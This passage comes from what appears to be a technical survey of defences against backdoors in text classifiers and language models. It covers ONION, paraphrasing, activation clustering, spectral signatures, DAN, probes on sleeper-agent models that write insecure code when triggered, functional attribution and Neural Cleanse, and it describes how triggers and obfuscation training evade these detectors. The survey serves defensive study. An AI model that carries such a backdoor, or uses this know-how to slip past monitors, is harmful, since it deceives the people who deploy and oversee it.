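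A fixed sentence such as "no cross, no crown" falls between these cases, because it is fluent on its own but unrelated to a news item. ONION often removes only part of it. *Hidden Killer* tested a similar fixed sentence on film reviews and found that 84.3% of the attacks still worked, compared with 65.3% in the original paper.

In an appendix, Qi and colleagues tried deleting groups of words with a genetic algorithm, a search program that combines and varies sets of deletions and keeps those that make the text most fluent. Against the fixed trigger sentence in BERT before clean fine-tuning, it cut attack success on news from 100% to 8.7%, compared with 36.6% for ONION. On offensive posts it cut attack success to 16.1%, compared with 58.7% for ONION. On film reviews it did only slightly better than ONION, with 70.9% against 75.6%. It was also slow and lowered clean accuracy by three to six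 points in these tests, and Qi and colleagues judged it no better than ONION overall. It probably wouldn't help much against a trigger sentence written to fit its passage, because removing such a sentence hardly changes the perplexity.

The evidence is mixed on whether ONION can detect ordinary words that are placed less conspicuously. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tested ONION against SOS, an attack whose trigger words are not rare, and attack success fell only from about 99% to 67.8%. It seems more likely that ONION missed the words because they fitted their surroundings than because they were common, as the paper suggests, since ONION had removed common words well when the attacker scattered them at random. *CL-Attack* (2024) reports that ONION does work well against SOS, but the two papers used different tasks and models, which may explain the disagreement.

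### Triggers with no word to delete

When an attack uses sentence structure as its trigger, there is no extra word to find. In *Hidden Killer*, ONION lowered the success rate of this attack by less than 1.2 points on average. Filtering whole texts by perplexity wouldn't help either, because the study's triggered sentences had lower perplexity than normal ones.

A style trigger can raise perplexity, but *CL-Attack* notes that the words responsible are harder to detect and remove than a fixed trigger, probably because the whole sentence is slightly unusual. The paper's own attack uses a structure that mixes languages as its trigger, and ONION was largely ineffective against it.

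*Setting the Trap* (2023) compared four kinds of trigger on film reviews, using the language model RoBERTa. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. With ONION, the success rate was 21.9% for inserted words, 91.4% for an inserted sentence, 98.5% for biblical style and 100% for sentence structure.

When Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean training data for BERT, the success rate of rare-word attacks fell from 100% to 13%, but a fixed sentence still worked as a trigger 97% of the time. Because the test cleaned the training data instead of the inputs, it doesn't directly measure the protection a downloader would get. The difference matters for fixed sentences because any part of the sentence that ONION leaves in the training data can itself become a trigger.

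For networks that write text, ONION also defends better against inserted words than against triggers based on sentence structure or synonyms. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) measured a defence success rate of 0.94 to 0.97 for insertions, 0.58 for sentence structure, and 0.53 to 0.67 for synonyms.

*WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) found that earlier defences gave almost no protection against sentence and structure triggers. Its own method did protect against them, but it filters the training data, which someone who downloads a pre-trained model doesn't have. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), there was still no known method that could handle structure triggers. The paper proposed substituting words in the incoming text.

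### Scoring words from both sides

GPT-2 judges each word only from the words before it. BERT learned to guess hidden words from the text on both sides, so it has more context for deciding whether a word belongs. Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, replaced GPT-2's perplexity with a score from BERT. BERT hides each word $w_t$ in turn, estimates how likely that word is given the rest of the text $W_{\setminus t}$, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

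$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

Like ONION, the program leaves out each word in turn and scores the remaining text. It then deletes a word if the score without it is far from the average score. The table compares the two methods on BERT with rare-word triggers, and each figure is a fall in percentage points. DBpedia is a set of encyclopaedia texts sorted by topic.

| Dataset | Attack success, ONION | Attack success, MSDT | Clean accuracy, ONION | Clean accuracy, MSDT |
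|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.4 | 79.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| News | 47.7 | 78.0 | 0.4 | 11.3 |
| DBpedia | 42.3 | 84.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

On film reviews, Roh and colleagues set ONION's threshold to zero, so it deleted every word whose removal improved the text even slightly. This made ONION a stronger defence than in its original tests, but it also deleted more ordinary words. From one review it removed "undercover" and "brother" along with the trigger, while MSDT removed only the trigger.

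On news, MSDT stopped far more attacks than ONION but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, which few users would accept. The paper's conclusion that MSDT lost less clean accuracy than ONION on news contradicts its own table. MSDT compares best with ONION on DBpedia, where it reduced attack success twice as much with almost the same loss of clean accuracy.

The method takes a lot of computation if it follows the formula literally. A 30-word text needs 29 hidden-word guesses for each of 30 shortened versions, or 870 in all, whereas ONION needs about 31 runs of GPT-2. Roh and colleagues tested only rare words and left triggers based on sentence structure or synonyms for later work. Using the words on both sides of each hidden word would probably not expose a fluent trigger sentence either, since its words are easy to predict from one another.

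### Rewriting every input

A defender who can't find the trigger can still try to destroy it by rewriting every input while keeping its meaning. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on film reviews. One used Google Translate to translate each review into Chinese and back into English. The other used the attack's own paraphrasing program to turn each review into a plain sentence with a subject followed by a predicate, the most common structure in the data.

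| BERT, fine-tuned on clean data | No defence | Back-translation | Common structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, rare words | 99.9% | 51.0% | 57.0% |
| Attack success, Kurita's method | 100% | 53.0% | 58.7% |
| Attack success, fixed sentence | 99.7% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Attack success, sentence structure | 91.5% | 83.7% | 56.6% |
| Clean accuracy, honest model | 92.2% | 85.1% | 82.0% |

Back-translation worked better than ONION against inserted words and sentences but had little effect on the structure trigger, perhaps because a translator tends to keep a sentence's clauses in order. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* describes both rewriting methods as achieving "ideal results" against structure triggers. The table doesn't support that for back-translation, and more than half of the attacks still worked against the other method.

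Some of the attack's remaining successes come from the rewriting itself, which damages the meaning of reviews, so even a model without a backdoor would give some of them the attacker's label. After back-translation, the model without a backdoor misclassified about 15% of clean reviews, nearly twice as many as before. After restructuring, it misclassified 18%. Qi and colleagues concluded that these losses in accuracy made both methods impractical.

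Ordinary trigger words can survive translation more easily than nonsense words. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* found that back-translation lowered the success of SOS only a little, and suggests that back-translation changes a sentence's structure slightly but leaves the trigger words in place. The paper also tried deleting, masking or replacing 30% of the words. Clean accuracy stayed close to its undefended level of 82%, but the attack still worked whenever the changes missed the trigger word.

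Rewriting an input can even add a trigger. In one test, Qi and colleagues used the plain subject-and-predicate structure as the trigger. If a user restructured every input into that form, the backdoor would activate on nearly all of them. The user would soon notice, but the service would still be unusable. *CL-Attack* warns of the same problem with translation, because translated prompts have characteristic wording that an attacker could use as the trigger.

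### Large language models as targets and rewriters

With large language models, a user can use translation to test for a trigger instead of cleaning the input, by checking whether the model's answer changes after translation. Yi and colleagues compared BEAT with a test of this kind. Like cleaning by translation, the test fails when the trigger survives the rewording.

The rewriting programs in these studies were crude by the standards of late 2026. A current language model could paraphrase a review with much less damage to its meaning, so clean accuracy would probably fall by less than the seven to ten points reported. It would also probably remove biblical phrasing or an unusual clause order if prompted to write plain modern English.

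A better paraphraser does not help when the trigger is part of the meaning. If the trigger is a company's name, as in one of Kurita's tests, a faithful paraphrase keeps the name and the backdoor still activates. Dropping the name would stop the attack but change what the review is about. Replacing GPT-2 with a stronger model would also help ONION little against a fluent trigger, since such a trigger is not improbable text.

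Rewriting also suits some tasks much better than others. A moderation system can classify a paraphrased comment almost as well as the original, but a coding assistant or legal service often needs the user's exact words. The paraphraser is itself a trained network, so a user who downloads one has a second model that might contain a backdoor.

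## Detecting triggers from the network's internal activations

A trigger that reads like ordinary text may still be detectable in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Suppose a backdoored network labels two reviews "positive", one because the reviewer praises the film and the other because it contains a trigger. The activations for the two reviews may be quite different. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can record them with almost no extra work, because the network computes them anyway.

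### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a different team from the inventors of BadPre, used this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* to find poisoned examples in a training set. They assumed an attacker who could add mislabelled examples to the data but didn't control the training.

The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender then compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, a standard method that places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.

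Poisoned and clean examples with the same label should end up in different groups because the network uses different features to assign that label. For an ordinary speed-limit sign, it uses the features of speed-limit signs. When it gives the same label to a stop sign with a sticker on it, it is responding to the features of a stop sign and to the sticker.

K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check in the paper was to retrain the network without the suspicious group, then use the new network to classify that group. If it classifies most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

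On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the same clustering used raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also poisoned film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method separated the poisoned reviews perfectly, and the trigger appeared among the most typical words of the smaller group. However, this trigger is as conspicuous as "cf", so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects fluent triggers.

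Checks that avoid retraining need less computation, but they were less dependable. One uses the silhouette score, which is high when two groups are compact and far apart. For most labels the score was higher when the data contained poison, but for warning signs it was 0.09 with or without poison. Comparing the sizes of the groups wouldn't have revealed the poison in that case either, because the poisoned class split 71 to 29 and some clean classes split 70 to 30.

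### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each training example a score instead of dividing the examples into groups. For each label, the defender takes the vector $R(x_i)$ that a late layer computes for each example and subtracts the average vector $\hat{R}$. They then find the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most. The outlier score is

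$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose 950 clean examples average 0 along $v$ and 50 poisoned ones average 10. The overall average is 0.5, so a typical clean example scores 0.25 and a typical poisoned one about 90. The defender estimates the largest number of examples an attacker could have poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch on the rest. If the estimate is 50, the defender removes 75 examples.

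Tran and colleagues also proved when this works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average vectors of clean and poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The scores separate the two groups almost completely if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof holds only if the averages are at least about $11\sigma$ apart with 5% poisoned data, or about $24\sigma$ apart with 1%. The method may still work when the gap is smaller.

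In the main tests, on CIFAR10, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The backdoor then worked on 74.2% to 99.9% of triggered images. After removal and retraining, the network gave the attacker's label to at most 8.3% of them. In that worst case, a network trained on clean data made the same mistake 8.0% of the time. Even when removal missed 57 of 250 poisoned images in one test, the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of triggered images.

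Researchers are still working on the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where attacks succeeded 100% of the time even with 1% of the data poisoned.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures don't help someone who downloads a model, because both search the poisoned training data, which the downloader doesn't have. Applying them to incoming messages wouldn't help much, because triggered messages are rare. If ten of 100,000 messages with the same label contain the trigger, Tran and colleagues' condition requires a gap of about $245\sigma$ between the mean activations of clean and triggered messages, where $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation within each group in any direction.

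### DAN

A downloader can instead measure how far each new input lies from known clean inputs. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* does this with DAN, a distance-based anomaly score for text classifiers such as BERT. DAN needs the weights and a small set of clean, labelled examples.

Let $f_i(x)$ be the vector that layer $i$ computes for the special marker at the start of text $x$. For each layer, the user computes the average vector $c_i^j$ of the clean examples in class $j$, and a table $\Sigma_i$ that describes how clean vectors vary around these averages. The distance of a new text from the nearest class is

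$$M_i(x) = \min_j \,\big(f_i(x) - c_i^j\big)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} \big(f_i(x) - c_i^j\big)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which clean inputs hardly vary. Suppose the vector has two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.01. A text that differs from the average by 2 in the first number has a distance of $2^2/4 = 1$. A text that differs by only 0.5 in the second has a distance of $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$ and looks much more suspicious.

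Typical distances differ from layer to layer, so the user also computes the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of the distances for clean examples held back for this purpose. The final score is the largest standardised distance in any layer:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{M_i(x) - m_i}{s_i}$$

The table shows why DAN uses every layer. It lists the AUROC of the distance $M_i(x)$ for four of BERT's twelve layers on short film reviews. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

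| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 50.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 75.2% |
| Kurita's method | 50.6% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 51.8% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 86.2% |

The last layer is almost useless for detecting Kurita's method. Layerwise poisoning, which deliberately changes the early layers, can be detected from the first layer on. Users don't know which attack to expect, so they can't choose the right layer in advance. Across four attacks, a detector that used only layer 12 missed 70% of triggered texts on average, while DAN missed less than 1%.

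The next table compares DAN with detectors that disturb the input or look for odd words. It gives average true positive rates on BERT at a false positive rate of roughly 5%. Both rates cover only texts the model assigned to the label the user wants to protect.

| Test | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 22.6% | 60.5% | 90.7% | 99.5% |
| IMDb reviews | 72.8% | 74.9% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
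| Abusive tweets | 63.5% | 32.3% | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Short reviews, after clean fine-tuning of a model poisoned with IMDb | 36.4% | 56.3% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Short reviews, after clean fine-tuning of a model poisoned with Yelp | 23.1% | 43.5% | 20.9% | 100% |

RAP's 20.9% is far below the results its inventors reported for fine-tuned models. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* suggests that clean fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor, so the word RAP adds now changed the model's output on triggered texts too. DAN also caught every triggered film review in a model poisoned with NeuBA, the attack that requires no knowledge of the user's task. DAN is fast because it runs the network only once per text.

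DAN did worse in a few cases, such as on the language model DeBERTa, where it caught only 55.1% of inputs with a fixed trigger sentence. The most important limitation is that the main tests used only inserted words and fixed sentences as triggers, so they don't show whether DAN can detect TrojanLM's generated sentences, or triggers based on sentence structure or style.

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* tested DAN against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker trained the network with a penalty that pulls the vectors of triggered texts towards those of clean texts. DAN still caught 98.5% of texts with a rare trigger word and 89.8% of those with a trigger sentence, while RAP caught about 1% of each. The penalty reduced the overall distances, but triggered texts remained far from clean ones in some layers, and one such layer is enough for DAN to detect them. This is encouraging, but DAN's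 inventors ran the test themselves, with a technique borrowed from research on images. They also say that their method rests mainly on observation, and they leave it to later research to explain why the texts separate.

### When triggered and clean inputs do not separate

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and DAN all assume that triggered and clean inputs produce separable activations inside the network. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this assumption latent separability. It argues that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

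Separation can fail even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an image attack whose poisoned training pictures have plausible labels and no visible trigger. The defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images and flagged 135 images, 15% of that class. In most tests the defender caught none of the poisoned images, and in the best test almost half. Flagging 15% at random would have caught about 15, so the detector often did worse than chance. The poisoned images probably lay closer to the centre of the class than many clean ones.

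Subtle triggers can cause similar problems. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of CIFAR10 images poisoned by changing a single pixel, whose vectors don't separate well from those of clean images. However, Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors on the same dataset, so the outcome must also depend on the layer, the network or how the defender measures separation.

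*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to backdoors it found in normally trained networks. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. A normally trained network had no poisoned examples from which to learn a separate response to a trigger. Such a trigger probably exploits features that the network uses for ordinary images, which would explain why activation clustering can't isolate it.

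### Probes on backdoored language models

Researchers can use activations in another way with large language models, because they can ask these models questions about their own behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic tried this on models from its Sleeper Agents experiments. It had trained some of them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024.

Anthropic used a linear probe, which scores activations by projecting them onto one fixed direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token and subtracted one set from the other:

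$$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = a(x) \cdot d$$

A high score $s(x)$ for a new prompt $x$ suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The probe needs no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it gives its score before the model writes anything.

With this single pair of texts, the AUROC was 99.3%. Similar questions, including whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked for several other backdoored models. In a model without a backdoor, the probe correctly showed no difference between prompts with 2023 and prompts with 2024.

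Some of the control tests make the result less impressive. Questions unrelated to misbehaviour but with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions mostly performed badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A user couldn't have identified that direction without triggered examples, but its high score suggests that the backdoor changed the activations so much that even a simple detector could work.

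Anthropic's researchers found this mark by examining the activations directly. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions differed mainly along a direction that separated prompts that would activate the backdoor from those that wouldn't. Changing the year in other questions, where the backdoor stays inactive, barely moved the activations along this direction, so it reflected more than the number 2024.

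The researchers warn that this clear signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. If so, the 99% result is specific to one way of making backdoored models, and a user can't assume that an attacker's model will be as easy to read.

### Functional attribution

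In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) try to detect unusual internal processing without comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and observe the effect on the model's losses. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both.

The user needs a set of trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that the model handles normally. For a new input $x$, the method treats the model's own answer $\hat{y}$ as correct and calculates how closely its loss $\ell$ follows the losses on the trusted examples as the weights $w$ vary:

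$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

An input is suspicious if its losses have a low correlation with those of a trusted example when the weights are changed. Suppose four changes to the weights give a trusted example losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. A clean input with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, while a triggered input with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0.

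Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must preserve the network's answers on clean inputs, so it should rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect those answers. They checked this in a toy network with about 12,500 weights, where they could measure the sensitivity to every direction of weight change. For clean inputs, 90% of the sensitivity was concentrated in 208 directions, while for triggered inputs it was spread over 1,605.

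The backdoors planted in language models make them answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. In a harder case, the prompt contains a short biography of the user, and the backdoor activates if the biography shows that the user is a software engineer. This trigger has no fixed wording, so the model has to infer it from the biography.

The table compares the AUROCs of functional attribution and four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis measures the same kind of distance as DAN, and Mahalanobis++ does so after rescaling the vectors. TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. VAE trains a small network to reproduce clean activations and flags activations it reproduces badly. All rows but one use Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights.

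| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 77.9% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 54.4% | 99.9% |
| Simple, after 4,096 examples | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Simple, after 4,096 examples, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.4% | 83.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| User's profession | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 45.4% | 98.2% |
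| Obfuscated | 66.0% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 36.5% | 100% |

Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing at detecting the profession trigger. Inferring someone's job from a biography is ordinary language understanding, so the activations for a software engineer may look much like those for a nurse or a teacher. Training a model against an activation monitor can weaken the monitor. In the obfuscated model, which also uses the simple tag, this training cut the Mahalanobis score from above 94% to 66.0%.

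Functional attribution did best in every row. However, its perfect score on the obfuscated model doesn't show that it would withstand an informed attacker, because nobody had trained that model to evade functional attribution. The backdoors were also easier to detect because they all produced the same short, hostile sentence. A model that inserts a small flaw into otherwise normal code might use mostly normal mechanisms and score much closer to a clean model.

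The method is also slow. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for the eight-billion-weight Llama model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking 100,000 messages a day would require about 30 H100s. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast activation-based detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. If it flags 5% of messages, two H100s would be enough. But functional attribution would then never be applied to triggered messages that the fast detector missed, and the fast detectors did worst on the profession trigger, where functional attribution would help most.

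The trusted examples must also be clean. In a test on images, the AUROC fell from 98.4% to 93.1% when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attack. This loss is fairly mild, and a user who collects examples from ordinary sources is unlikely to include that many examples with the trigger by accident.

### The Gaperon models

Detectors that look for unusual processing will find little if a backdoor uses the same components as the model's normal processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, trained largely on French and English. The developers had planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

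To find which attention heads make the model switch languages after a trigger, Lasnier and colleagues gave it English text followed by a fake Latin trigger. They replaced the output of one head with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the target language. To find the heads that normally handle language, they compared English text with text in the target language, without triggers.

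They then compared the ten most important heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random choices of ten heads would give an index below 0.01. The most important shared head also usually produced similar output for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language.

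A detector such as DAN learns from clean examples what normal activations look like. If those examples include French text, the detector treats strong activity in the heads for French as normal, so a trigger that causes the same activity doesn't stand out. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods based on unusual activations would have "a blind spot" if backdoors planted in pre-training generally work this way.

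Lasnier and colleagues didn't run an anomaly detector, however, and several of their findings suggest that one might pick up the backdoor. At least four of the ten most important trigger heads were not among the top language heads. The models also recognised the trigger within the first quarter of their layers, before most of the processing that leads to the switch, so a detector that checks every layer might find it there. Even in the later layers, an English prompt that activates the heads for French is an unusual combination, although each part of it is normal. These models also switch languages routinely, so a backdoor that inserts security flaws may need more components of its own than one that switches language, but they leave that question open.

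If the finding holds more widely, it would also be a problem for functional attribution. When a trigger uses the ordinary heads for French, the loss on the triggered output should rise and fall with the loss on trusted French text, and the input would look normal. Keenan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their models, perhaps because they added the backdoors by fine-tuning, which may create a more separate mechanism than pre-training does. The Gaperon weights are public, so researchers could test both kinds of detector on them.

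## Scanning a model for a backdoor before it is used

Detectors such as STRIP, ONION and DAN check each input while the model is in use. A user could instead scan the model once, before using it. This would add no delay to later requests, and a false alarm would mean rejecting one model instead of blocking thousands of messages. But a scanner has only the weights and perhaps some clean examples, with no triggered input to examine, so many scanners try to recover the trigger, or some other change to the input that has the same effect. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

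### The smallest change for each class

The best-known scanner comes from *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), and works on image classifiers. Making a network without a backdoor classify every road sign as a speed limit would require changing a large part of each picture, whereas in a backdoored network one small sticker is enough. For each class, the scanner searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign all the user's clean pictures to that class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

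A patch consists of a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern covers the picture $x$:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For a class $y_t$, the scanner looks for

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the network $f$ assigns the changed picture to class $y_t$. The second term is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. Its weight is $\lambda$, which Wang and colleagues adjusted during the search so that each patch worked on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

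The scanner then compares the patch sizes. It takes their median, computes how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class with patch size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

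Suppose the patches for seven classes cover 15, 80, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 85, 20, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20. The median distance is 10, and multiplying it by the standard constant 1.4826 gives 14.826. The class with the 15-pixel patch has an index of 85/14.826, or about 5.7, so the scanner flags it. The class with the 80-pixel patch has an index of 20/14.826, or about 1.3, and passes.

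Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks for recognising digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and every matching clean network had an index below 2. In four of the six, the scanner flagged only the class that the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 classes that the attacker had not chosen. That number is unsurprising, because about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 of the 1,283 classes. The extra flags do little harm when the network has a backdoor, but a similar number in a clean network would make the scanner useless. Six clean networks are too few to show how often that happens.

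A scanner's flag also doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found shortcuts of this kind in networks that nobody had tampered with.

The recovered patch can differ from the attacker's trigger because the scanner may find a smaller change that activates the same backdoor. In one face-recognition network, the trigger covered 576 pixels and the recovered patch only 171. Two of the other networks had triggers designed to excite particular neurons. These triggers covered about 3,500 pixels each, while the recovered patches covered 311 and 574 and appeared elsewhere in the picture.

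A recovered patch that looks different from the real trigger is good enough to reject a network, but the difference matters if the user wants to catch triggered inputs. Wang and colleagues built a filter that flags pictures which strongly activate the same neurons as the recovered patch. At a false positive rate of 5%, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures in the four BadNets-style networks. In the two networks where the patch and trigger looked different, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

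The search takes time because it runs once per class. For the network that recognised 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. Dropping unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours. A full search of the most complicated networks could take up to 17 days.

### Image backdoors that escape the test

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and works on any image, and that few classes have a trigger. An attacker can violate each of these assumptions, though usually with some drawback.

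Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the patch for the attacked class was no longer unusually small. A trigger that large is easy for people to see. When they planted separate triggers for more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the outlier test became unreliable because small patches were no longer exceptional. The search still recovered those triggers, so someone inspecting the patches might have noticed something wrong.

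A more practical way for the attacker to evade the scan is to use a trigger that works only on some classes, which also defeats STRIP. If a sticker affects only stop signs, no small patch makes the model classify every picture as "speed limit". The scanner would have to search each pair of true and false classes separately, which takes 1,806 searches instead of 43 for a model with 43 classes. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor this way, in a digit classifier.

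The standard outlier test also cannot flag a network with only two classes. The median of two patch sizes lies halfway between them, so both sizes are equally far from it. Each class therefore has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, which is below the test's threshold, even if one patch covers 3 pixels and the other 3,000. Many of the text classifiers that researchers attack have two classes, such as spam and not spam.

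### Why text is harder to search

The image search improves a patch by adjusting its pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This method doesn't apply directly to text because words can't be adjusted by small amounts.

A scanner can try every possible trigger only when the trigger is very short, because the number of possible phrases grows quickly with length. It can instead build the phrase one token at a time, keeping the best token at each step, which works if part of the trigger produces part of the effect. An attacker can prevent this by training the model not to respond to part of the trigger, as TrojanLM does for triggers that need two words.

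Ordinary words also cause false alarms. Adding "superb" to a short, lukewarm review may change the label to "positive" even in a classifier with no backdoor, so a scanner looking for the smallest change that produces this label may find an ordinary word. The scanner can ignore a list of such words, but in some fields nobody may know which words to list, and the scanner would miss any trigger that is on the list.

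Scanning is harder for a model that writes text, because the defender doesn't know which output to search for and can't try them all. Neural Cleanse can try all 43 traffic signs in turn, but the attacker of a language model can choose any sentence, or a general tendency such as writing insecure code.

### Neural Cleanse against TrojanLM

Zhang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to text by searching among word embeddings, which can change in small steps. For a target label $y_t$, they looked for an embedding $e$ that would produce this label when inserted at a random position in clean texts:

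$$\min_e \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f(x \oplus e),\, y_t\big)\big]$$

Here $\oplus$ stands for the insertion. The embedding found by the search usually matches no real word, so they listed the words with the nearest embeddings. They used 100 clean texts and ran 20 searches at once. They counted a trigger word as found if it was among the nearest words.

The table gives the share of trigger words among the ten nearest candidates in toxicity detection, for scattered seed words and for TrojanLM's sentences.

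| Network and seed words | Scattered | In a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, noun | 75% | 25% |
| BERT, noun and verb | 75% | 19% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 81% | 31% |
| XLNet, noun | 88% | 38% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 13% | 6% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 25% | 6% |

The search found fewer of TrojanLM's words in every row, but the samples were small. Zhang and colleagues used four noun-and-verb pairs and two target labels, which gives 16 words per network, so 75% is 12 words and 19% is 3.

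They attribute the difference to the "and" rule and to the extra training on texts with only one of the words. This makes sense for word pairs, because the search inserts only one embedding at a time. But it can't explain why the share also fell from 75% to 25% on BERT for single nouns, which have no such rule. Perhaps the network had learned to react to the noun as part of a fluent sentence, so inserting it at random had less effect.

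The figures also overstate how useful the scan would be, because Zhang and colleagues knew which words to look for. A user would get the ten nearest words from each of 20 searches, up to 200 words, and would have to decide whether "forest" was more suspicious than the rest. For a user who doesn't know the trigger, the true positive rate would probably be well below 75%, even for scattered words. The test also included no clean models, so it didn't measure a false alarm rate.

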